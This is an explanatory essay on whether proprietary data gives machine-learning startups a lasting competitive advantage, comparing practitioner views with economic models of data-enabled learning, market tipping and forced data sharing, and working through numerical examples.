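# Proprietary data as a competitive advantage for machine-learning startups

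## Why data is said to be scarce when algorithms are not

A data moat is a competitive advantage that lasts because rivals cannot obtain the data that a product needs, or an equivalent for it. Investors were already applying the term to machine-learning companies in the 2010s. The argument for data moats rests on scarcity. Machine-learning software works by finding patterns in example data. Researchers publish most of the methods for finding those patterns, and several companies rent out trained models or give them away. A startup is therefore unlikely to keep competitors out by owning the methods, and the obvious alternative is to own the data.

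### What goes into a trained model

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input (an email, an X-ray, a question) into an output (spam or not, a diagnosis, an answer). The algorithm determines how the numbers combine and how training adjusts them. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right one, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. Training therefore requires an algorithm, data, computing power (compute), and people who know which methods work, which examples are useless and when a training run has gone wrong. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) attributes the cost of a large model mainly to compute, data and talent, and does not list the algorithm as a cost.

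A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Anyone with access to the resulting model can then adapt it. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data for a narrower task. Another is retrieval, which adds information without changing the model. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

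Most companies in the data-moat debate are application startups, young firms that sell a product for a particular task and usually build it on another firm's foundation model. A startup that reviews contracts, for example, might fine-tune a model on ten thousand agreements that lawyers have marked up, or retrieve each client's earlier agreements as needed. In both cases, the startup would like the agreements to be proprietary data, meaning data whose holder can stop others from using it, whether by secrecy, contract, law or technical control.

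Some startups buy such data or begin with it, but many more hope that their customers will generate it. Economists call it data-enabled learning when a product improves through the data its customers produce. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everybody, as when a translation service learns from all its users' corrections. This makes the service more attractive to people who have never used it. In within-user learning, the data improves the product only for the customer who supplied it, as when a phone keyboard learns one person's odd spellings. This doesn't make the keyboard more attractive to new customers, but its owner will be reluctant to switch.

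Rivals can get around a lack of proprietary data by using synthetic data, which is generated by a program or model rather than collected from the world. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Why so many algorithms are public

Machine learning grew up in universities and corporate laboratories where researchers made their names by publishing. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and described it in an open paper that competitors then built on. Developers then shared software too. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its annual AI Index, counted 5.58 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025.

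Companies went further and released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone who downloads one gets the results of the developer's compute and data along with the algorithm. Meta made its Llama 2 models free for research and commercial use in July 2023. Such releases can also benefit the developer because, as Vipra and Korinek pointed out, a firm that dominates an open-source ecosystem can attract talent, steer the direction of the field and build a loyal user base. Developers who keep their weights private mostly sell access instead, charging by the amount of text processed, so rival startups can rent the same model.

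Methods also spread against their owners' wishes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes this to researchers gossiping and changing employers, and to outsiders reconstructing methods from the little that their inventors have made public. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that a result is possible apparently makes it much easier to achieve.

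### How far the premise holds in late 2026

The claim that algorithms are not scarce is weak at the top of the industry. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable systems were also the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Of 95 notable models released that year, 80 came without their training code and only four were fully open-source, according to Fudan University's summary of the same index. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a single year.

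More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic has useful methods that competitors can't find in published research.

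The hidden methods also seem to matter a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published some of Anthropic's internal data on model training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has an interest in that conclusion, but one comparison in the data supports it. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement must have come after pretraining, and Kaplan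 points to reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right, some of the most valuable algorithms in the world are scarce, and the usual argument for data moats starts from a false premise. But what researchers call "algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that they normally measure it by how much less training compute a model needs this year to match last year's capability, so it covers every improvement that compute does not explain. The essay suggests that data probably accounts for most of this progress. It cites as the best case for this view Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which argues from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes of recent years mattered as much as improvements in the training data.

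Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn against reading too much into the ratio. Small models have limited capacity and suffer more from bad text than large ones do, and much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

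A rival explanation is that some algorithmic changes save more compute the more of it a developer uses. In one study that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. When the study's results are extrapolated to the scale of recent models, nearly all the gains come from two changes that Google's laboratories published, the transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data.

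Progress that comes from data mostly doesn't favor companies simply for having a database. Every body of text in Patel and Han's experiment was public, and the improvement between 2019 and 2025 came from better scraping and filtering of pages that anyone could collect. Large developers also spend billions on data-related costs, according to Epoch AI, including purpose-built environments for reinforcement learning. That spending gives them an advantage over startups, but the advantage comes more from money and skill than from exclusive possession of data.

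The claim that algorithms are widely available is therefore untrue for a company trying to build the world's best general model, but it is close to true for an application startup, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven for cyber capabilities (October 2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concluded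 that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the general lag could be nearer eight months than four.

Eight months is still not long, and many products do not need a frontier model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models of that summer could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had generated Anthropic's revenue. Businesses were already switching to open models to cut costs, Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less.

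However, the supply of good models depends on other companies' decisions, which change. Epoch AI describes Meta backing away from open releases after arguing strongly for them, Alibaba leaning the same way, and Baidu going from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. It also notes that frontier developers could keep their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. A startup that treats good models as a utility, like electricity, is assuming that its suppliers will keep providing them.

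### Four links in the data-moat claim

Even if data is scarcer than algorithms for application startups, scarcity alone does not make it a moat. Cheap, capable models leave data as the thing a startup might own, but they also let a competitor attempt the same task without that data. Data protects a business only if four conditions hold at once.

1. The data improves the product. The relation between the amount of data used and the quality that results is the learning curve, and it may flatten early, so that a company with ten times the data has a product nobody can tell apart from its rival's.
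2. Customers value the improvement. They compare whole products, and each product has a standalone value, which is what it is worth to a customer before any learning from customer data. An entrant with a much better interface or a lower price can win with a worse model.
3. Rivals cannot get an equivalent. They might license similar records, generate synthetic ones, distil the leader's model, or simply ask the leader's customers, who often own the data and may be happy to supply two vendors.
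4. The lead outlasts changes in technology. A new foundation model may do straight out of the box what an older one did only after fine-tuning on years of records.

The claim is true only if all four of its steps hold, which makes it weaker than it sounds in a pitch. If a founder gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the probability of a moat would be about 24%. These figures are invented, but a sceptic needs to refute only one step to defeat the claim.

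### Ng's conditions and Casado and Lauten's objection

Andrew Ng, who leads the venture studio AI Fund, recalls that for a few years some investors asked every AI startup's founders about their data moat, as if each startup ought to have one. In his letter *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Ng writes that whether a startup should have one depends on the circumstances.

On this account, data gives a company little protection when performance levels off. Ng's example is a general speech recogniser, where people transcribe with 95% accuracy. A company at 94% has little room to improve, and a competitor will find it much easier to go from 90% to 91% than the leader will to go from 94% to 95%. Data also gives little protection when the task doesn't change. Spoken words will match the same written words for a long time, so a latecomer has time to accumulate recordings. The same is true when better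 tools, such as synthetic data, let a competitor build the product from a smaller dataset.

Proprietary data protects a company more when performance keeps improving across all the dataset sizes companies can realistically reach. Ng's example is web search, where rare queries make up a large share of all searches, so a search engine goes on learning from clicks long after a speech recogniser would have stopped. Data also protects more when the subject matter changes quickly, because the model then needs a constant supply of fresh data, which the company with the users has. Ng thinks this is one reason social media companies are hard to dislodge. If only one leader can survive in a market and users switch easily, even a slightly better product may win the whole market, as with a ride-sharing company whose data gets passengers to their destinations sooner. A customer's own data can also make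 that customer slow to leave, especially if it would be hard to export or make sense of elsewhere. This works through within-user learning or plain inconvenience, and can happen even if the data never improves the product for anyone else.

*The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) is much more critical of the idea. It was written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had promoted "data network effects" and returned to the subject in a 2025 essay. Casado and Lauten first object to the name. In a true network effect, each new participant makes the network more valuable to the others because participants deal with each other directly. A telephone, for example, is worth more when there are more people to call. Netflix viewers don't deal with each other, but their viewing habits improve the recommendations, which attract more viewers, whose habits provide more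 data. This is a scale effect, which Casado and Lauten consider a weak one.

Economies of scale ordinarily improve with size, because a company spreads a fixed cost over more sales. With data, they argue, each useful new item costs more as the collection grows, because a company collects the easy examples first and must then find, secure and label rare ones. Each new item is also worth less, because more and more of the new data repeats what the company already holds or applies only to a few odd cases. Their example is a customer-support chatbot whose coverage of questions stopped improving well short of complete. Data also goes stale, and a larger collection takes more work to keep fresh. Competitors with less data can still add useful items cheaply, so they catch up as the leader slows down.

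Collecting enough data to start is not hard either. Casado and Lauten call the amount needed to begin training a "minimum viable corpus", and say that a startup can assemble one by crawling the web, trading favours with early users, borrowing from other domains or generating it. They mention a startup whose handful of engineers used synthetic data to beat two huge incumbents with decades of records from all over the world. They do not name the startup, so nobody can check the story, but it is an example of a data moat failing to protect established companies from a startup.

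The argument is incomplete because diminishing returns shrink a lead without eliminating it. A follower can close most of the distance at low cost, but must spend as much as the leader did to close the rest. The value of the remaining lead depends on customers. Two points of accuracy are worthless if customers barely notice them, but in a cancer screen they may notice very much. Casado and Lauten concede that a screen that is 85% accurate will get far more use than one at 80%, that the use will bring more data, and that the data may widen the difference, though they have not seen many such effects in practice. Economists have since built formal models of this feedback.

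The two accounts appear to contradict each other on rare cases and on freshness. Ng says a long tail of unusual events helps data protect a leader, while Casado and Lauten say it is a reason more data stops helping. Much depends on whether the unusual events recur. Somebody will type a rare search query again, and a search engine that has recorded what the last person clicked is better placed to answer it than one that has not. A rambling complaint about a lost parcel may never come in the same form twice, so storing it doesn't improve a simple system. For freshness, the difference depends on who pays to keep the data current. A social network's users update its data every day for free. A mapping company that has to send out cars pays to record every changed street, and its old maps protect it less each year.

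Casado and Lauten also allow more exceptions than their title suggests. The credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, along with LexisNexis, have dominated their markets for decades with proprietary data because of how those industries are structured, and they mention pharmaceuticals too. Data protects best, they say, where the sources are few or will not deal with more than one vendor, as with some government buyers. The need to pass a demanding security review to reach sensitive records can also keep competitors out, and a vendor that handles those records responsibly may be given access to more. Even public data can protect a company if cleaning and standardising it takes so much money and specialist skill that a newcomer would have to start from scratch. Nearly all of these exceptions concern the third link, whether a rival can get equivalent data, and the quantity of data plays little part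 in them.

All three writers have a financial interest in the question. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and the notice beneath the essay says that some of the firm's information comes from companies in its own funds and that the firm has not independently verified it. Ng's studio builds AI companies. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, since an investor may want to play down moats before buying a stake and play them up before selling one. The writers' experience with companies they have met has some value, but those companies are a selected sample. Neither text reports how many startups claimed a data moat, how many kept their lead, or for how long.

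## Economic models of when data protects a leader

Most economic models of data and competition start from a feedback loop in which firms collect data from sales and use what they learn to sell more. The models disagree about when this loop protects a leader, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a firm can attract customers with low prices and whether additional data eventually stops being useful.

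### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers over infinitely many periods. Both firms have the same cost of serving a customer. Each product has a standalone value, s, plus a learning value, f(N), where N is the number of periods in which the firm has already made sales. The learning value never falls as sales accumulate, and it stays flat after M periods of sales because more data no longer improves the product.

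Customers have no loyalty to either brand and all buy whichever product gives them the most value for its price. The winner of each period therefore serves the whole market and moves one step along its learning curve, while the loser stays where it was.

This gives both firms a reason to sell below cost. A sale today brings data that improves the product later, so a firm will give up as much money now as it expects to earn back. Hagiu and Wright start from the point where both firms have finished learning and the better product wins. They then work backwards, finding the lowest price each firm would accept at each earlier point. Their Proposition 1 reduces the result to a single number, Δ. The entrant wins every period from now on if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least Δ, and otherwise the incumbent does.

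The formula is Δ = L(incumbent) − L(entrant), where for each firm

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + … + δ^(M−N)·f(M)] + δ^(M−N+1)·f(M)

The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period, so at a δ of 0.9 that dollar is worth 90 cents. The square bracket adds up the learning value the firm would offer in each period until it finishes learning, if it won every time, with less weight on later periods. The last term covers the periods after learning ends. Multiplying by (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one, so L is a weighted average of the learning value the firm would offer over its whole future. Today's gap between the two products is only the first part of Δ.

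### A worked example

Suppose that an incumbent and an entrant have the same learning curve, in which data adds $0, $6, $9 and $10 to the product's value per customer per period after zero, one, two and three periods of sales. The incumbent has finished learning and the entrant has not begun, so the incumbent's data currently makes its product worth $10 more to each customer per period.

The incumbent's L is 10. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's L is 0.1 × (0 + 5.4 + 7.29 + 7.29) + 0.6561 × 10, or about 8.56. Δ is therefore about $1.44. An entrant whose product is $1.44 better in standalone value takes the entire market, even though its product is $8.56 worse overall on its first day.

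The entrant wins by paying for its data. The incumbent in this example will go down to cost and no further, since it has nothing left to learn. An entrant with a standalone advantage of $2 would have to charge these prices to beat it:

| Period | Entrant's learning value | Entrant's total value compared with incumbent's | Entrant's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $8 worse | $8 below cost |
| 2 | $6 | $2 worse | $2 below cost |
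| 3 | $9 | $1 better | $1 above cost |
| 4 onwards | $10 | $2 better | $2 above cost |

The entrant loses $10 per customer in the first two periods and then earns a profit forever. At a δ of 0.9, this plan has a present value of $5.59 per customer, so it's worth doing. At a δ of 0.5, the same plan has a present value of −$8.25, and the entrant stays out. Δ is then about $6.10, more than four times as high as at a δ of 0.9, though nobody's data or product has changed.

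### Patience and access to capital

A data moat therefore protects an incumbent less when the entrant's investors are willing to wait, because the entrant loses money early and profits later. An entrant with a million customers would need $10 million to get through the first two periods in the table. If it can't raise that money, the incumbent is safe from it, no matter how good the entrant's product would have become.

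The discount factor also depends on the length of a period, which here is the time it takes to climb one step of the learning curve. For an entrant whose capital costs 20% a year, δ is 0.83 if each step takes one year, and the entrant needs an advantage of about $2.30. If each step takes three years, δ is 0.58 and the entrant needs about $5.30. Data that accumulates slowly, such as the long-run outcomes of medical treatments, should therefore protect a leader better than data that a popular app can gather in a month.

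Hagiu and Wright give both firms the same discount factor, although startups usually pay more for capital than established companies do. In this example, the incumbent has finished learning, so its discount factor doesn't affect who wins and only the entrant's matters.

The entrant's freedom to cut prices matters more. Hagiu and Wright assume that serving a customer costs enough that a firm can price below cost and still charge more than zero. Much software costs very little to serve, so pricing well below cost would mean paying people to use it, which would attract people who want the payment. If both products have to be free, customers compare only what they would get today, and the entrant needs the full $10.

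The entrant also needs time. Hagiu and Wright solve another version of the model, which ends on a date that everyone knows. If our two firms have five periods left, perhaps because a new technology will then replace both products, the entrant needs an advantage of about $4.86 to win, instead of $1.44 in the endless version. An entrant with an advantage between $3.52 and $4.86 therefore loses, even though it would have created more value in total. In the endless version, the winner is always the firm that would create more value over time, so a data moat protects a leader only when keeping the leader is efficient. Customers may still pay high prices because of the moat.

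### Longer and steeper learning curves

The shape of the learning curve affects Δ even if the data is worth the same in the end. If the final learning value is still $10 and δ is still 0.9, but the value rises in a straight line, Δ is $1.87 when the climb takes three periods, $2.63 when it takes five, and about $6 when it takes twenty. The original curve rose most in its early steps, so the entrant caught up on most of the value after one period of losses. On a long straight climb, it stays behind and keeps losing money for years. This formalizes Ng's point about products that keep improving with more data.

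An entrant that learns faster can overcome the incumbent's advantage. If a better algorithm makes the same periods of sales worth $0, $8, $12 and $14 to the entrant's customers, Δ falls to about −$1.90 with δ at 0.9. The entrant then wins even if it starts with no data and its standalone product is slightly worse. With δ at 0.5, it would still need a standalone advantage of $4.75. Founders who claim that they will learn faster than an incumbent therefore have an argument that works in theory, but only if their investors are willing to wait.

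### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

So far the firms have pooled all their customers' data, which is across-user learning. Hagiu and Wright then solve the model for within-user learning, in which N counts how often a particular customer has bought from the firm. The condition for winning is identical, with the same Δ, but the profits are very different.

With the original learning curve, δ at 0.9 and two products of equal standalone value, the incumbent wins. Under across-user learning, a single customer who tries the entrant does nothing to improve it. The $10 gap therefore persists, and the incumbent can charge $10 above cost forever, which is worth $100 per customer in present value. Under within-user learning, a customer who uses the entrant for three periods gains a second supplier that has learned as much about her as the incumbent has, and the two must then compete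 for her on price. Switching would cost her $10 in the first period, $4 in the second and $1 in the third, or $14.41 in present value, which is the most the incumbent can extract from her.

The switching cost grows with use. A customer who has spent one period with a firm would lose $9.51 by starting again with an equally good rival. After two periods she would lose $13.41, and after three, $14.41. This assumes that customers look ahead. If they think only about the current period, the incumbent earns as much from within-user learning as from across-user learning.

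The strength of an application startup's pitch about its data depends partly on whether what it learns from one customer improves the product for others. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives the example of a company whose customised language model improves as its employees use it but does not pass what it learns on to the general model. Such a company may be slow to leave its vendor, but its data does not help the vendor win other clients. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, conclude that a firm is easiest to defend when its product improves both for each customer through that customer's own use and for all customers through their combined use.

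### When data creates a true network effect

The basic version of Hagiu and Wright's model supports Casado and Lauten's objection to the term "data network effect". A customer who can switch freely each period has no reason to care what other customers will do, because she can take the better deal now and switch later if others move.

A customer has to guess what others will do in three situations. In the first, the product improves while she is using it, as cloud software often does, so its value to her depends on who else signs up now. In the second, she pays once and uses the product for years. In the third, the product combines across-user and within-user learning, so she wants to be with the firm that everyone else's data will improve, and she would lose the personal history she has built up if she switched later. This can happen even with free products.

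Suppose the product in the worked example improves while people use it. Customers' expectations about each other can then protect the incumbent. If customers expect each other to switch whenever switching together would benefit them, the entrant needs an advantage of only $0.49. If they all expect everyone else to stay with the incumbent, it needs $1.44. The difference is pure inefficiency, and it grows the further the entrant is behind when each extra period of data adds less than the one before.

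It's unclear how often this happens. Hagiu and Wright (2020) give Google search as a likely case, because it learns both from all users and from each individual user. But Hagiu's 2024 slides list it among products for which coordination between users is irrelevant. The classification depends on how much a user's own search history improves her results, which is an empirical fact that can't be derived from a model.

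Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning* that even a true data network effect tends to be weaker than an ordinary one. Users rarely notice that other people's data is improving a product, so they are less likely to stay for that reason. A rival can also buy data more easily than it can buy a community. Hagiu's example of an ordinary network effect is the classified-ads site Craigslist, which took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees because buyers go where the sellers are.

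### Why forced data sharing can hurt customers

Hagiu and Wright show in Proposition 5 that making a leader share the data that keeps rivals out can leave customers worse off. They assume that both firms have the same learning curve and that the incumbent has reached the top of it. In each period, the entrant has some chance of receiving everything the incumbent knows.

If a law will give the incumbent's data after one period to the entrant with the $2 advantage in the table above, that entrant no longer has a reason to spend $8 per customer on data it will soon get free. It sells at cost and waits. The incumbent faces weaker competition, so it wins the first period while charging $8 above cost. From the second period on, the entrant has the data and wins. Customers then do as well as they would have without the law, so the law leaves each of them $8 worse off overall.

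The result reverses if the entrant is weaker, with an advantage of only $1. Without the law, it would never have won, and the incumbent would have kept the market at high prices. In this case, the law makes each customer about $35 better off in present value.

In this example, sharing hurts customers when the entrant's advantage lies between about $1.35 and $10. Nearly all of that range is above $1.44, where the entrant would have won without help. The main danger is therefore that a law requiring sharing will subsidise an entrant that would otherwise have spent its own money. Hagiu and Wright also find that within-user learning widens the range, which here would start at $0.49, because firms compete harder for each customer without sharing, so sharing can reduce competition more.

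In the model, sharing data never reduces total value, meaning profits plus customers' gains. But the incumbent has already finished learning when the law takes effect, so the model can't show whether the prospect of sharing would have discouraged the incumbent from gathering the data.

Privacy rules can also backfire. A rule that slows learning for every firm does no harm to an incumbent that has nothing left to learn, but it hinders an entrant that needs each new customer's data to catch up. The RAND Journal of Economics version of *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) analyses privacy policy formally, along with "killer data acquisitions".

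### Markets that tip

In Hagiu and Wright's model, one firm always serves everybody because customers differ only in their data. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, allow the two firms to share the market and find that the sharing almost never lasts.

The firms' products are free to users, and each user brings in a fixed amount of revenue, for instance from advertising. The firms compete on quality and take turns investing in it. Improving quality by x costs a firm γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period. The first term is the ordinary cost of innovation. The second is the added cost of lacking data, which falls from αx for a firm with no users to zero for a firm with every user. A small lead in quality brings more users, which makes the next improvement cheaper and widens the lead.

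Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the set of starting positions from which both firms keep some users shrinks exponentially as the time horizon gets longer. If α and γ are both 0.5 and 20 periods remain, the market stays shared only if the starting gap in quality falls within a band less than 0.035 wide, out of a possible 2. Outside that band, one firm ends up with all the users. Innovation then nearly stops, because the losing firm knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost and gives up, which leaves the leader with little reason to improve.

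Patience helps the leader in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, whereas it helped the entrant in Hagiu and Wright's. When firms care only about the present, Prüfer and Schottmüller's leader lets its rival survive and just cancels out the rival's small improvements. When firms give the future some weight (δ = 0.25), the leader invests until the rival gives up, and then stops investing for good. In both models, patience helps whichever firm can sacrifice profit now for a permanent position. An entrant in Hagiu and Wright's model can do this by cutting its price. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, firms compete only by investing, which costs the follower more than the leader.

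The other crucial assumption is that quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would slow down as it got close and the follower would catch up, provided it kept some users. Their result therefore fits web search better than it fits Ng's speech recogniser, which is already close to its limit. They also assume that only the previous period's users reduce the cost of innovation, so in their model an old stockpile of data is worthless and the leader's protection comes entirely from its current flow of users.

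Prüfer and Schottmüller are more optimistic about data sharing than Hagiu and Wright. If both firms have access to the same user data, they face the same costs and the market no longer tips. The follower never charged a price, so it has no subsidy to withdraw. The overall effect on society is ambiguous, but they think a gain is likely when the data effect is strong.

In some economic models, a firm might also carry its dominance from one market into another if data about users in the first helps it improve a product in the second. This threatens startups because a large company could enter their market with no customers there but plenty of relevant data from elsewhere.

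### Learning algorithms that compete for users

Most of these models treat the learning curve as fixed. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates the learning. Two firms each face the same ten options, such as ten ways of ranking search results, with unknown success rates. A firm learns about an option only by trying it on a user, so testing a doubtful option risks giving that user a bad result. Each new user goes to the firm with the better average over its last 100 results.

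A firm that experiments can lose its users this way. On one of the three test problems, a firm using Thompson sampling, an algorithm that balances experimenting with exploiting what it has learned, competed against a firm using a greedy algorithm, which always chose whatever had worked best so far. When both firms started together with only 20 free trials each, the firm using Thompson sampling won 31% of users. With 250 free trials each, it won 72%. Thompson sampling was the better algorithm in the long run, but without a long enough protected period, the firm using it lost users before it could benefit.

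A modest head start in data produced a large lead in market share. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm 200 extra rounds alone in the market, then erased the reputation it had earned but let it keep the data. On the same test problem, when this incumbent used Thompson sampling, it left the entrant with at most 15% of later users, whichever algorithm the entrant chose.

The model puts entrants at a severe disadvantage because every user switches at the slightest difference in reputation and no firm can offer a discount. Aridor and colleagues suggest that prices might prevent the spiral by compensating early users for experiments. They also tested a version in which 10% of users choose a firm at random. Over 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling's share against the greedy algorithm rose from 30% to 76%. A startup with a small but dependable stream of users, such as a few clients on long contracts,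 may be able to learn enough to overtake a rival that never experiments.

### Models in which followers catch up

*Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) models an industry with so many firms that none can influence the market price. The best way for each firm to make its product keeps changing, and quality falls with the square of the gap between the method the firm chooses and the best one. Production generates data about the best method. Bigger firms produce more, so they learn more, improve their quality and grow further.

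Diminishing returns weaken this loop. If the target never changed, a firm that started with an error variance of 1 and collected observations with a noise variance of 1 would have an error variance of 0.1 after 9 observations and 0.01 after 99, so the last 90 observations would remove only 0.09. In the numerical exercise, the benefit of scale still outweighed diminishing returns, and the largest firms became substantially larger once production generated data. However, Farboodi and colleagues chose mostly round numbers for the parameters and say the model needs more careful calibration before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

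New firms then enter the model with no data, but they collect more of it from each sale. They make poor products and lose money at first, but they overtake the old firms if they can finance that phase. Hagiu and Wright reached much the same conclusion using a different approach. In both analyses, an entrant can overtake the old firms only if it is a better learner or has a better product.

Farboodi and colleagues also find that entrants overtake incumbents sooner when the target changes quickly, because the incumbents' old data loses its value. Ng thought that rapid change protects the leader. Both can be true, because rapid change increases the advantage of whichever firm collects more new data, whether that is the leader or an entrant.

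All these firms get their data from customers, but *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (Dong, Elzayn and colleagues, 2019) models two firms that can try to buy a new dataset at a fixed price. Users stay with a service until it makes a mistake and then switch, so market share depends on the firms' relative error rates. A firm that is 99.99% accurate gets 99% of the market if its rival is 99% accurate. In any stable outcome, either both firms try to buy the dataset and chance decides which one gets it, or neither tries.

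When a coin toss decides which firm gets new data, the gap between them narrows on average. Suppose the leader has 200 units of data and the follower has 100, market share is proportional to data, and 100 new units come up for sale. The leader's share starts at 67%. It would rise to 75% if the leader got the data and fall to 50% if the follower did, for an average of 62.5%. Users would prefer the leader to get the data, because that would improve the best product, which most people would be using. However, the model covers only one round, and new users bring no new data, so it leaves out the feedback that drives the other models. Dong and colleagues list that feedback as a question for future work.

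### Data that many firms can use at once

Dong and colleagues initially let only one firm buy the dataset, but data can be sold to more than one. Two firms can train on the same records without making each other's models worse. Economists call such goods nonrival, hence the title of Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). When Dong and colleagues let both firms buy the dataset, market shares still became less unequal.

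Data is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of a dataset doesn't stop others from using it. Society gains if a useful dataset reaches every firm that could improve a product with it, because the extra use costs almost nothing. But the firm that holds the dataset may lose its lead by sharing it, so data is often scarce only because its holder restricts access. A startup can't count on a dataset's size to keep it scarce. If the startup licensed its records from a hospital, the hospital still has them and can sell them again unless the contract forbids it.

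Nonrivalry also explains Hagiu and Wright's finding that forced sharing never reduces total value. The entrant gains without making the incumbent's product worse. Sharing can still be a bad idea if the prospect of it leads firms to collect less data, or if it exposes people's private information. The finding doesn't account for either effect.

### Whether better data efficiency helps small firms

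Machine-learning researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, argue that this is only partly good for startups. They distinguish an access effect, which lets firms with little data reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets firms with a lot of data do better than before.

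The access effect should dominate when performance has a firm ceiling. The performance effect can favour large firms for several reasons. A 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they are reliable enough, and an improvement may get only the data-rich firms to that point. And if the best product takes the whole market, an improvement that helps every firm equally leaves the same firm in the lead.

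Small gains in accuracy can also be very valuable when accuracy is already close to 100%. A system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time completes 99 tasks, on average, before its first error. At 99.9% it completes 999, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the leader's product run about ten times as long without a mistake. A rival that improved from 80% to 90% over the same period would gain far more accuracy, but its product would still average only nine tasks before an error.

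Hagiu and Wright have a more precise result. A foundation model in effect gives data to every firm that builds on it, because it has already learned much of what they would otherwise have to learn from customers. In the worked example, giving each firm data equal to one period of sales reduces Δ from $1.44 to $0.49, because the incumbent had nothing left to learn and the entrant skipped its most expensive period.

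The effect reverses if neither firm has enough data yet for it to be useful. Suppose learning is worth nothing until the fifth period of sales and $10 from then on, and the incumbent has had two periods of sales and the entrant none. With δ at 0.9, Δ is $1.39. If a new technique brings both firms two periods closer to the threshold, Δ rises to $1.71, because the incumbent benefits from its lead sooner. A new foundation model should therefore hurt leaders in fields where data already makes products work well and help them in fields where nobody's product works yet.

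### What the models take as given

In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms know both learning curves exactly. In reality, the entrant in the table would have to persuade investors to lose $10 per customer based on a forecast. If investors think the entrant's curve has only a 50% chance of being right, the plan with a present value of $5.59 is no longer attractive, because failure could cost them nearly the whole $10. Uncertainty may therefore protect incumbents more than data does. It may also attract too many entrants when investors are overconfident, and the model doesn't show whether too little or too much entry is more common.

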